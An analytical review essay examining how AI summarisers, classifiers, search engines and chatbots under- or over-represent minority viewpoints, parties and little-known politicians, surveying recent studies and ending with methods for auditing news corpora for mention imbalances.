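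Three annotators judged whether each statement expressed each viewpoint. They often disagreed, so the researchers dropped 310 statement-viewpoint pairs in which only one annotator saw the viewpoint. This made the labels more reliable but removed many of the doubtful cases that a classifier would have to label in practice. The researchers then trained seven language models on 70 per cent of the remaining pairs and tested them on 20 per cent. The best, GPT-4o mini, had an overall F1 score of 91.7 out of 100.

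| Viewpoint | GPT-4o mini | Range of the other six models |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration as a management issue | 92.2 | 54–93 |
| Immigrants as victims | 91.0 | 63–82 |
| Immigrants as a threat | 92.3 | 55–85 |
| Easier or unchanged entry | 89.7 | 49–100 |
| Restricting entry | 92.4 | 55–85 |
| Economic benefits | 49.4 | 49–50 |
| Economic costs | 49.0 | 48–83 |
| Integration and multiculturalism | 49.7 | 49–50 |
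| Preserving cultural identity | 90.9 | 47–62 |

A score near 49 almost certainly means that the model found none of the examples, rather than about half. The scores fit a method that calculates F1 separately for "yes" and "no" answers, then averages the two. If a test has 82 statements, only one of which expresses the view, and the model answers "no" every time, F1 for "yes" is 0 and F1 for "no" is 2 × 81 ÷ (2 × 81 + 1), or 99.4 per cent. The average is 49.7, which five of the seven models scored on economic benefits. GPT-4o mini's 49.4 fits one missed example and one false alarm.

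The same arithmetic implies that the tests for economic costs and for multiculturalism also had one positive example each. No model found the examples for economic benefits or multiculturalism, but two of the weaker models found the one for economic costs. Fadda and colleagues say that economic benefits and multiculturalism are heavily under-represented in their data, and they attribute the low scores to this imbalance. Their explanation is plausible, but a single example cannot show whether a model would find half of all such statements or none of them. Some of the high scores are just as unreliable. The 89.7 for easier or unchanged entry is consistent with a test in which the model found the only two positive examples and produced one false positive.

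The overall score hides the problem because it pools all the viewpoints, and common ones supply most of the positive examples. If each viewpoint counted equally, GPT-4o mini's average would be 77.4. Its score of 49.7 for integration and multiculturalism is consistent with one missed example and no false positives. An analyst using this output to study the press would conclude that none of the test statements supported integration or multiculturalism, and might blame journalists for leaving out a viewpoint that the classifier had missed.

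More examples clearly helped overall. Without further training, GPT-4o mini scored 77.8 when given the statement and the sentences around it, and training raised this to 90.3. Adding a description of the speaker from Wikidata, a free database of facts about people and organisations, raised it to 91.7. The other six models did better with one kind of background than with both. Every prompt already contained a description of the viewpoint, so the experiment does not show whether better definitions would help. Even with training and both kinds of background, the best model missed the three rare examples. Fadda and colleagues plan to try artificial examples of rare views.

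Information about the speaker could make some minority views harder to detect. A politician's party is a misleading clue to their view when they depart from the party's position, a risk that Fadda and colleagues acknowledge. Descriptions of speakers can also be out of date or too recent. The sample description of Keir Starmer identifies him as prime minister since 2024, but he was leader of the opposition when the articles appeared.

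### Summarising a thousand opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines whether summaries of public consultations, rather than news, leave out rare views more than their rarity would justify. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and another 1,000 how AI had changed their lives. Each participant also said whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Language models summarised all 1,000 answers to each question, and a smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each answer.

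All the models represented self-declared minority opinions less well than other opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. One point on the five-point rating that people used equals 0.125 on this scale, so the largest gap is about two thirds of a rating point.

The researchers then defined minorities without asking anyone, using a sentence embedding of each answer. Among answers with the same stance or topic, they picked out those most isolated from their neighbours. The average gap for these answers was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. In a wider test of ten questions with 300 answers each, the gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size.

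Neither definition quite captures minority viewpoints, meaning positions that are rare in the corpus. People who think they disagree with most Americans may still give a common answer. One of the isolated answers came from somebody who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. That is more an unusual detail than a viewpoint, and a summary of 1,000 answers can reasonably omit it. The groups that met the two definitions also overlapped by less than 10 per cent.

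The scoring model is another weakness, because its scores correlated at only about 0.5 with human ratings of how well a summary represented an opinion. Many self-declared minority answers were hesitant ("I'm not sure"), and the model may rate vague answers as poorly represented whatever the summary contains. The random groups rule out group size as the explanation for the lower scores, but they don't rule out this bias. Still, the two definitions of a minority picked out nearly separate sets of people, and both sets had lower scores, which makes a real loss more likely than a fault in either definition. The size of the loss may differ in news, because each participant in a consultation contributes one text, while a news archive can contain the same official's opinion hundreds of times.

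Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, attribute such losses to asking a model to decide what the texts collectively say and put it into words at the same time. They separated these two tasks when summarising film reviews. Software first recorded whether each critic liked the plot, the script and so on, then a formula combined these opinions, and finally a language model wrote the summary. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well without this separation, but smaller ones did not. Separating the tasks made the results more consistent.

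Using a formula to combine opinions does not by itself protect minority views. The researchers' method picks the overall verdict that differs least from the individual critics' verdicts. If seven critics like a plot and three dislike it, and the formula simply adds up the disagreements, "good" gets 3 and "bad" gets 7, so the verdict is "good", as in a majority vote. However, an editor can inspect the formula and change it. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for automated news writing, addresses the problem more directly by producing a separate summary for each stance as well as a merged one.

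### Combining articles from left, right and centre

Exchanging Trump's and Biden's names can change a summary of a single article. When a model combines several articles, it must also divide the summary between outlets that disagree. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested how models do this, using 742 American articles about 181 events. Each event had at least one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Thirteen openly available models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families summarised each event.

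The researchers scored the summaries on five measures:

- **Neutral tone:** the share of sentences with neutral sentiment.
- **Equal shares:** the gap between the most and least represented political camps.
- **Matching shares:** how far the summary's political mix departs from that of its sources.
- **Names kept:** the share of people, places and organisations in the articles that the summary also mentions.
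- **Sentiment towards names:** how closely the summary's tone towards the main names matches that of the articles.

Medium-sized models did best overall. Gemma with 12 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion each scored best in their families on four of the five measures, although both families included much larger models. The pattern was weaker for Qwen, whose largest model was best on neutral tone and equal shares but worst on matching the sources. This is a good reason not to assume that a bigger model is fairer, but it doesn't identify a best size and may not apply to commercial models, which the study did not test.

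Even when the input contained equal numbers of articles from each camp, only 4 to 22 per cent of the summaries' content was classified as centrist, instead of a third, which gives an amplification ratio between 0.12 and 0.67. However, the input shares come from ratings of the outlets, while a classifier estimated the output shares from the text. A centrist outlet may print many sentences that the classifier would label left or right, so some of the apparent loss could have occurred before any model wrote a summary.

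Political balance is also a poor guide to whether minority views survive. A summary could divide its space evenly between left, right and centre and still omit the depot protest, which belongs to none of them. The share of names kept is more relevant, and it was only 7 to 10 per cent. Some loss is unavoidable in a short summary, and the measure counts a president and a protest organiser equally, so it cannot show whether the names kept were the prominent ones. But when Huang and colleagues instructed the models to be fair or balanced, the share of names kept fell in all three model families. Asking for balance between the main camps may therefore leave less room for people outside them.

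### Whether the first article counts most

Rare views would be at a further disadvantage if models gave the most weight to whatever came first and the input put prominent sources at the top. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested for this order effect using 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one supportive of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to the first article, whatever its stance, than to the second or third, with no difference in closeness between those two.

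Position had a modest effect, explaining between 4 and 7 per cent of the variation in similarity. Two other measures, of shared wording and factual consistency, showed no significant effect. The similarity measure compares embeddings of the words in the summary and an article, so a higher score might mean that the summary used the first article's vocabulary rather than that it left out the views in the others.

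Huang and colleagues, however, found no significant effect in any of their 195 tests comparing random order with putting the left, centre or right article first. They measured political balance, not similarity to the first article, so their result does not directly contradict Ma's. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the consultation study as evidence that order matters, and that study's introduction lists order bias among its findings. But the study's appendix reports no consistent trend when two models summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions. Order may influence a summary's wording, but there is little evidence so far that it decides which views appear.

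### Accurate, calmer and still incomplete

The most favourable evidence on AI summaries of news comes from Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets and ran each one through the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The rest contained something the article did not confirm, usually because of loose wording or added background. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics.

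The summaries were also milder than the articles. About 28 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, though most kept their slant, and 95 per cent of neutral articles got a neutral summary. More than half of the articles that expressed anger got a less angry summary. Summaries toned down 41 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23 per cent of those hostile to them, which Xia and colleagues think may reflect how the articles express the two attitudes. The study is large, tests products that people use, and checked its automated labels against human ones, so it is strong evidence that these tools do not routinely distort the articles they summarise.

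These findings are compatible with the loss of minority views, because the study's accuracy test only checks whether the article supports each sentence of the summary. Detecting omissions would require checking whether each view in the article appears in the summary. Suppose an article has eight calm sentences on how closing the depot would save money and two angry ones from the protest organiser about stranded pensioners. The summary "The council will close the depot to save money" is accurate and less angry than the article, but it omits the only opposing view. The browsers also summarised one article at a time, so the study could not measure which views disappear when a model combines many articles.

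Moderating the tone of a summary could also contribute to the loss of minority viewpoints. In the Canadian coverage of deaths involving the police, relatives spoke of grief and anger, while officials used procedural language. A summariser that avoids angry language might keep the relatives' complaint in milder words or drop it. Xia and colleagues did not test which happens, but they warn that tone can convey how urgent or important an event is.

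*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion by comparing model summaries with human ones. It examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 models and recorded whether each summary pushed readers towards a particular interpretation, for example through loaded wording or selective omission. The larger models' summaries often did this more than the BBC's own human-written summaries, especially in political news, where the human rate was already about 53 per cent. Both results can be true because Xia and colleagues compared summaries with the original articles, and a summary may be less slanted than the article but more slanted than a journalist's summary of it. The BBC study also used older models, and a one-sentence summary has to omit more than a browser summary does.

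### Proportional space or a guaranteed mention

A summary could be expected to give each view the same share of space as its sources do, or to mention every distinct view at least once. Choosing between these standards requires a judgment about how much space a rare view deserves, which cannot be settled by improving the model.

The best argument for proportion is that readers learn from a summary how common each opinion is, as well as which opinions exist. If 98 articles support a policy and two oppose it, a summary with one sentence for each side makes opinion look evenly split. Guaranteeing every view a mention also requires someone to decide which views are distinct, and a group could gain space by presenting one position as five.

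The best argument for guaranteeing minority views a mention is that readers cannot weigh a view they have never heard of. If a 200-word summary allots space in strict proportion to coverage, a view that fills 2 per cent of the coverage gets four words, which in practice means leaving it out. A reader who would have come across that view by reading the newspaper for a month will not learn of it from the summary.

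*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares rules for choosing a few opinions to represent many participants. One standard from voting theory, called justified representation, applies to any group of at least n/k people who agree on some opinion, where n is the number of participants and k is the number of opinions chosen. At least one member of the group must approve of a chosen opinion. If 1,000 people participate and five opinions are chosen, the standard protects such groups of 200 or more. A group with 2 per cent of the participants has no guarantee unless at least 50 opinions are chosen.

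The standard is weak because two very popular opinions may satisfy it, leaving the other places open to any opinion. A stricter version also divides the participants as evenly as possible among the chosen opinions. Hafid and colleagues added a rule against choosing near-duplicates. On data from real online consultations, no method was best on every criterion, but theirs gave the best compromise between proportional representation and diversity when there were one to five places.

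The political news study seems to show a similar conflict. In all three model families, the model that came closest to giving left, centre and right equal shares also departed furthest from the mix in its sources. Huang and colleagues regard this trade-off as natural. But 75 of their 181 events had exactly one article from each camp, and for those events equal shares were also proportional. Part of the conflict must therefore come from differences between the two measures, since one counts labelled sentences and the other uses a classifier's confidence about the whole summary.

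Giving views space in proportion to their frequency is easier to defend when summarizing a consultation than when summarizing news. Each participant in a consultation counts once, so a view's share measures its support among those who took part. In a news corpus, the share measures how often journalists reported the view, not how many people hold it. A proportional summary therefore reproduces the skew in coverage. This strengthens the case for guaranteeing minority views a mention in news summaries, provided the summary also shows how rare those views were. A short sentence such as "Two of the 100 articles reported residents' objections to the closure" would not mislead readers about how much coverage the objections received.

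## Prominence in the answers of search engines and chatbots

Many more people ask Google or ChatGPT about an election than see a topic list or a word vector. Outside researchers cannot inspect the text and ranking rules behind these products, so they submit questions, count how often the answers mention each party and politician, and compare the counts with external baselines. This method can show that a system over-represents a party, but it seldom shows why.

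### Search engines before the 2024 elections

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) audited four search engines and two chatbots in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024, and again before that year's American presidential election. Automated browsers in five European countries and 15 American counties typed phrases such as "european parliament parties", none of which named a party or politician. They collected 4,358 first pages of results from Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, including 1,455 about the European election.

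The researchers searched each result's headline and web address for parties and politicians, and sorted the European ones into five families, from radical left to radical right. Most results led to general election sites and mentioned no party or politician. On Bing, only 7 per cent of the European results contained a political mention. The radical right was the most mentioned family on all four search engines, and on Yahoo and DuckDuckGo it had more mentions than the other four combined.

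The researchers found that the radical right's share of mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points above its share of the seats projected by polls, 32 points above its share of seats in the outgoing parliament and 17 points above its share of press mentions. Its share of press mentions was therefore about 13 points above its projected seat share. Press prominence accounts for less than half of the 30-point gap, and the other 17 points arose somewhere between the press and Google's results page.

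The press baseline comes from about 21,500 news items that popular outlets published in the two months before the vote, whereas the search results come from the final week. A burst of late stories about the radical right would have raised Google's figure even if its ranking treated all parties alike. The baseline also counts each article once, however many people read it, and a search engine may rank widely read ones higher. These differences could explain part of the 17-point gap, but probably not all of it.

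The number of pages also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the European results came from only six phrases and their translations. Browsers that send the same phrase from the same country at the same moment mostly receive the result of one ranking decision. Damião and colleagues therefore ran additional tests that treat each query as one observation. They found a consistent pattern across queries and countries, except on Google in Germany and Austria. The radical right was over-represented even in Ireland and Portugal, where its parties were weak.

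Damião and colleagues suggest several causes, including heavier traffic to pages about the radical right, more searches for its parties and better optimisation of their websites. The first two are circular, since a page that ranks highly also attracts more visits. The researchers did not measure tone, and many of the mentions may be critical.

In the United States, the search engines mentioned the two main parties about equally often. The study did not count smaller American parties, so the American half of the audit shows little about rarely mentioned actors.

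### Chatbots in the same audit

The evidence on chatbots is much more limited. It consists of 205 answers, 128 of them about the European election, from ChatGPT, which had no web access, and Microsoft's Copilot, which did. Both chatbots refused to answer some questions, and in the American test they rarely named a politician or party.

In the European test, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would predict, but not more than the press did. A model that reproduced the skew of its corpus, with an amplification ratio near 1, would give this result. However, the press articles date from April to June 2024, and a model without web access is very unlikely to have used them. The comparison therefore holds only if older text had a similar skew. With so few answers, the test could also have missed a moderate difference.

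Both chatbots also mentioned Green parties more often than the search engines did, and more often than most of the baselines predicted. One of those baselines was press coverage, so news prominence does not explain the result. Damião and colleagues suggest that later training and content moderation may affect which parties the models name.

### Voting advice in the Netherlands

Asking a chatbot which party to vote for is a harder test because the answer has to put one party first. In *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?*, de León, Votta and colleagues report that one in ten of 1,220 Dutch citizens said they were likely to consult a chatbot about parties, candidates or election issues.

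The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 2025 and published the main results in *AP warns* (2025). The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80 per cent. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30 per cent and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25. The BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never came first, even when the voter's views exactly matched theirs.

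The authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). The 150-seat chamber had 15 parties (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025). A voting aid that matched every profile to its own party would therefore put each party first equally often.

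Seats and polls give higher baselines. The two parties won 62 of the 150 seats in 2023. Polls before the 2025 election gave them just over a third of the vote, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* (2025).

| Baseline | The two parties' share | Chatbots' 56% ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares among 15 parties | 13% | 4.2 |
| Opinion polls | About 35% | 1.6 |
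| Seats won in 2023 | 41% | 1.4 |

Equal shares are the right baseline for judging the advice, because the profiles were equally divided among the parties. The other two rows help explain the chatbots' choices. A chatbot that ignored the profile and guessed in proportion to each party's support would have named the two parties about 35 or 41 per cent of the time, and the real chatbots named them more often than that.

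Part of the excess could come from counting only first choices. Suppose a model gives a right-wing profile a 40 per cent probability of matching the PVV and 35 per cent of matching JA21, a smaller right-wing party. If the chatbot always names the most probable party, it names the PVV every time, so a five-point lead in the model becomes a hundred-point lead in the advice. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, similarly suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model picks the party that seems a safe choice on the voter's side of the spectrum and may fail to distinguish parties with similar programmes.

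Prominence may make a party seem the safe choice, but the test does not identify the cause. The authority blames unverifiable training data and wrong or outdated information from the internet, but it inspected neither. Two of the test's results fit poorly with a simple effect of prominence. The chatbots recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although it is a young party with comparatively little media coverage. They put the VVD first much less often than the two leading parties, although it had supplied the prime minister from 2010 to 2024 and must have had enormous coverage. The wording of the profiles, the policies that the press associates with each party and the companies' own adjustments could all have contributed. To test prominence directly, researchers would have to count how often the press mentions each of the 15 parties and check whether chatbots also recommend the most-mentioned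 ones for profiles that belong to other parties.

A second Dutch test, before the municipal elections of March 2026, concerned parties with far less national coverage. According to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the software company Beeble, five chatbots named a specific local party in fewer than 1 per cent of their recommendations. The figure is second-hand, but it fits a report headline in the *voting aid* section of NL Times that chatbots ignore local parties. Local parties often win a significant share of the municipal vote, so the omission is hard to justify by votes or seats.

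Danish evidence is less specific. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

### What a correlation with training data can show

Companies seldom publish the training data of commercial chatbots, so the best evidence on its role comes from open models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the policy positions in the training data of three model families with those the models express. Because the study covers policies, its results bear only indirectly on which politicians a model names.

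The researchers sampled documents from each dataset and used a language model to label them as supporting or opposing eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. A dataset's stance is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. With 60 documents in favour and 40 against, the stance is +0.2. The researchers then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting aids. Each statement had 72 versions, and the models answered each version 30 times.

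This produced eight pairs of numbers for each model, one per policy. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the correlation between the data's stances and the model's averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.96.

A correlation calculated from only eight points is imprecise. For Falcon, one of the models, the correlation was also 0.88, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.98. Squaring those limits shows that the two sets of stances could share as little as 21 per cent of their variation or as much as 96 per cent. For another model, Pythia, the interval included zero. The seven pairings are also not independent, because five involve versions of the same model, OLMo 3.

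The datasets' stances also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, even though the researchers had chosen models with little or no shared training data. If Falcon's stances correlate at 0.88 with those of its own dataset, they must correlate at 0.71 or more with those of any other dataset this similar to its own. The result therefore cannot separate the effect of a model's own training text from that of opinions common across the web. Ceron and colleagues describe the relationship as an association, and say it does not establish that changing the data would change the model in proportion.

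A correlation also cannot show whether a model amplifies the stances in its data. If a dataset's stances on three policies were +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3, and the model's were +0.3, +0.6 and +0.9, the correlation would be 1 even though the model had tripled every stance. The study is reasonable evidence that models tend to favour the positions that are common in web text, but testing whether a rarely mentioned party gets a smaller share of mentions in the answers than in the corpus would require counting names in both.

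### When chatbots search the web

In a training corpus, one more article about a backbencher hardly reduces a president's lead in mentions. But a chatbot that searches the web before it answers may read only ten pages. If a voter asks about the backbencher's district, one new page could supply a tenth of what the chatbot reads. A new page about the president would have to be chosen over thousands of others. New text therefore has the most influence on subjects about which little has been written.

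Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, traced how AI models searched for information on the 35 US Senate races of November 2026. On each of the campaign's last 18 days, they asked five models the same question about each race, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. A model first draws on what it learned in training, then writes its own search queries, reads some of the results and cites a few of them.

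The models differed in what they searched for and what they cited. Claude searched for polls in 30 per cent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 per cent, while GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions and hardly ever for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news, and it almost never cited campaign or government sites. Uneven press coverage therefore matters more for a model that relies on news. A challenger whom the press has neglected can reach GPT's answers through a good campaign website, but would have more trouble reaching Claude's.

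Most pairs of models shared less than 10 per cent of their sources when answering the same question on the same day. This may overstate how much the content of their sources differed, because two models could cite different sites for the same report. GPT's most-used news outlet was the news agency AP, and Claude's was Yahoo, which republishes articles from elsewhere. Miyazaki and Thompson focused on searches and sources, and did not report how often each candidate's name appeared in the answers. Their results show where prominence could affect an answer, but do not measure the size of the effect.

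*US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (The New York Times, 2026) gives a small example of a campaign affecting the answer itself. Chatbots at first gave only basic information about Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature. When asked whom to support in the Democratic primary, one recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, and cited her focus on small businesses. Lloyd then published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, and when asked again, the chatbot favoured him.

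Nothing suggests that Lloyd had become more famous. But a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. A proper test would repeat the question many times before and after the change, and ask about similar candidates who had not changed their websites. The explanation is more credible because new text can reach chatbots' answers quickly. Caucus AI, a company that studies how chatbots present politicians, found that newly published Wikipedia text reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes, far too quickly for the chatbot to have been retrained on it.

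Publishing text is most likely to help when the question already points to the race or the candidate. A search prompted by a question about which Missouri primary candidate to support could find Lloyd's page, but a question about which politicians care about small businesses prompts a much wider search, in which better-known people have far more pages. Retrieval models also miss some relevant pages, as the tests with Wikipedia entries showed, so they may not find even a good page. The Dutch local parties suggest that publishing text may not be enough, since most of them presumably had websites and programmes, although it is unclear whether the chatbots in that test searched for them.

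One small website influenced chatbots' answers about elections across the country. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes *Washington Post* tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an obscure site that one man built with AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22 per cent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude relied on established non-profit voter guides in the first round of tests but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

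A citation does not prove that a page shaped the answer, because the model might have written the same thing without it. A shared mistake is better evidence, because independent sources are unlikely to make the same one. The Ballot Brief credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. The site also merged two Californian candidates called Robert Garcia into one profile. A word vector similarly mixes people who share a surname, but the person with more coverage usually dominates it, whereas the mixture on a retrieved page depends on whoever wrote the page.

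## How to audit a media corpus

An audit should show where an imbalance arose, because the right fix depends on it. The press may have rarely covered a politician, the archive may lack the relevant articles, a program may have missed the name, or the model may have reduced the politician's share. Auditors can tell these causes apart only if they count mentions before they train a model and count again after every step that removes or changes text.

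In a hypothetical archive of articles about a 100-member parliament, one party leader has 6,000 of the 10,000 mentions of members, another has 2,000, and the other 98 members share the remaining 2,000.

### Define the corpus

The auditor first records which outlets, dates and sections the archive contains, and how many articles come from each outlet. The counts matter because some outlets publish far more than others. Hoxha and Qirici (2026), in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, analysed 8,358 Albanian articles from 124 sources. The largest source supplied 667 articles and the median one 23, so totals for the whole collection reflect the busiest outlets much more than a typical one.

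An audit should also record periods when a source's articles are missing from the corpus. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News*, studied 1,364 American news websites using GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events and names from online news. Some newspaper chains had blocked GDELT's software for part of the period, so the researchers left out those months, which would otherwise have looked like months in which the newspapers covered nothing. If a chain's local papers were the only ones that wrote about certain legislators, the gap would also lower those legislators' shares of coverage.

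An archive can also contain material that isn't news. For *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), Carragher checked by hand 200 websites from an unfiltered list and found that only 66 per cent were news sites. The others included some of the web's largest platforms. Removing such platforms cut the measured concentration of American news traffic to a quarter of its previous level.

Some news articles now contain AI-generated text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran a detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classified about 9 per cent as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at small local outlets. These articles could bring a language model's existing associations about politicians into the corpus, so the auditor should at least record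 publication dates and, where possible, the share of articles that contain AI-generated text.

### Count the duplicates

An audit works best with two totals, one that counts every copy of an article and one that counts each article once, because some questions call for counting copies and others do not. Suppose that in the parliamentary archive, 3,000 of the first leader's mentions are in syndicated copies and nobody else's are.

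Searching for identical text misses many copies of an article. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* reports a test in which people compared every front-page article from 973 American newspapers on four days between 1930 and 1974. Nineteen per cent of the duplicate pairs had no sequence of ten words in common, often because of small scanning errors. Two standard methods based on shared word sequences scored 74 and 75 out of 100 for agreement with the human grouping, while two methods that compare document vectors scored 92 and 94. The difference is probably smaller for digital articles, which have no scanning errors, but editors still cut and reword agency copy. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle, since the faster vector method processed 10 million articles in under 12 hours on one graphics card.

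The auditor also has to define a duplicate. In that study, two articles counted as duplicates if they came from the same original, however much an editor had shortened them. Reports that only shared a quotation did not count, and neither did updated versions of a story. Two people should apply the rules to the same sample, and the auditor should report their agreement after correcting for chance. Almost no randomly chosen pairs of articles are duplicates, so labellers who missed every duplicate would still agree nearly all the time.

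The rate of copying varies too much to correct for it with a standard discount. UDaily's *Different channel, same news* describes a study of 861 American television stations over 91 days. In 39 per cent of local markets, at least two stations aired newscasts that were at least half word-for-word identical. In Latvia, *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (2025) traced 47 per cent of online articles about one local government reform to the national news agency.

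If the only aim is to fit a topic model, a simpler check may be enough. Schofield and colleagues advise training the model with slightly more topics than the analyst wants and looking for topics that reproduce a repeated text. If the copies stay in one or two topics, the analyst can ignore those topics and leave the corpus unchanged. This does not correct mention counts, so the parliamentary archive still needs both totals.

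### Find and link the names

For a parliament, the search should start from the official list of members. This shows which members are never mentioned, whom a program that detects names in the text would miss. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched a large training corpus this way for little-known people. An algorithm searched for thousands of names in one pass, and the researchers treated any name with fewer than 100 matches as unseen. That left 322 names, which they reduced to 156 by hand.

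Exact search also produces errors. It counts the colour brown as a mention of a member called Brown, and it misses misspellings and phrases such as "the member for the northern district". The auditor therefore needs a list of variants for each member and should require a first name, title or party near any surname that is also a common word.

Finding people who are on no official list, such as the organiser of the bus depot protest, still requires name-recognition software. Hoxha and Qirici compared two such systems on Albanian news. In the articles they could compare, Gemma 4, an openly available language model, listed 1,860 people's names and GDELT listed 799. The two lists shared 562 names, about 70 per cent of GDELT's list but only 30 per cent of Gemma's.

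The overlap between the two lists gives an estimate of how many names both systems missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many animals they failed to catch. If every listed name were correct and the two systems missed names independently, the articles would contain 1,860 × 799 ÷ 562 ≈ 2,640 names. The two lists together contain about 2,100, so both systems would have missed about 540. The true figure could be higher, because both systems probably find the same easy names, or lower, because some names on the longer list may be wrong.

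The model also returned people's names for only 8.25 per cent of the 8,358 articles. Hoxha and Qirici limited each answer to 250 tokens, or word fragments, and told the model to leave out uncertain names. Both choices could exclude obscure people, since an article that names many people needs a longer answer, and an unfamiliar name is more likely to seem uncertain. The study cannot confirm this because it had no hand-labelled answers and did not compare famous people with obscure ones.

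Other tests do make such comparisons, though not on political news. In *Padārtha* (2026), a test on classical Sanskrit, every system recognised names from its training data far more often than new ones. Linking a name to the right person is a separate task with a similar problem. *Generative Multimodal Entity Linking* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 linked 72.0 per cent of common names correctly but only 37.5 per cent of rare ones. A method designed for the task raised the figure for rare names to 57.5 per cent. GPT-3.5 is outdated, so these results show the kind of error to look for, not its present size.

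Name-recognition software can also miss the names of famous people. The program in *A Hybrid Deterministic Framework for Named Entity Extraction in Broadcast News Video* (2026) found 74 per cent of the names in its test and was inconsistent at recognising surnames that are also ordinary words, including "Trump".

Linking errors can move mentions from obscure people to famous ones. Among the 142 million mentions that *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) found in historical newspapers, the most frequent "persons" were Smith, Brown and God. In *Similarity measure for Public Persons*, Stöckl (2018) shortened "Donald Trump" to "Trump" to count people in Reuters articles. This is convenient when most uses of a surname refer to one person, but it would also give a leader the mentions of any backbencher with the same surname. In *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage*,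 Chen, Bruno and Roth (2023) linked each name to the Wikipedia page it most often leads to, so when two people share a name, the less-linked one is never counted.

An auditor can miss fewer names by running several name recognisers and keeping any name that at least one finds. *The art of connections* (2024) did this with three programs and left false names to be removed in later steps. The auditor should then check a sample by hand, separately for prominent and obscure people. If the software finds 95 per cent of the two leaders' 8,000 mentions and 60 per cent of the 98 ordinary members' 2,000, it will record 7,600 and 1,200. The ordinary members' share would then fall from 20 to 13.6 per cent before any model was trained. Dividing each count by its detection rate restores the original figures.

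Researchers also deliberately remove obscure people from their data. Chen and colleagues kept only the 1,000 most frequent people, places and organisations in 1.8 million articles. In *Developing a Natural Language Understanding Model to Characterize Cable News Bias*, Benson and Cruickshank (2023) kept a name only if it was among the five most frequent in a programme's transcript and appeared in at least three sentences, partly to limit the amount of analysis needed. Carragher and Carley dropped events that fewer than three outlets had covered. These cut-offs suit studies of how outlets differ on major subjects, but they would remove most of the people in a study of backbenchers.

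Topic modellers often delete infrequent words as well, and *Analysing the Impact of Removing Infrequent Words on Topic Quality in LDA* (2023) notes that no common standard exists for preparing text for LDA. An audit should therefore report how many of the 100 members remain after each filter.

### Choose baselines and measure concentration

Skew ratios compare each politician or party with a baseline, while concentration describes the whole distribution in one number. The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each person's share of mentions, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It equals the probability that two mentions drawn at random with replacement refer to the same person. Its reciprocal, the effective number, is how many equally covered people would produce the same index.

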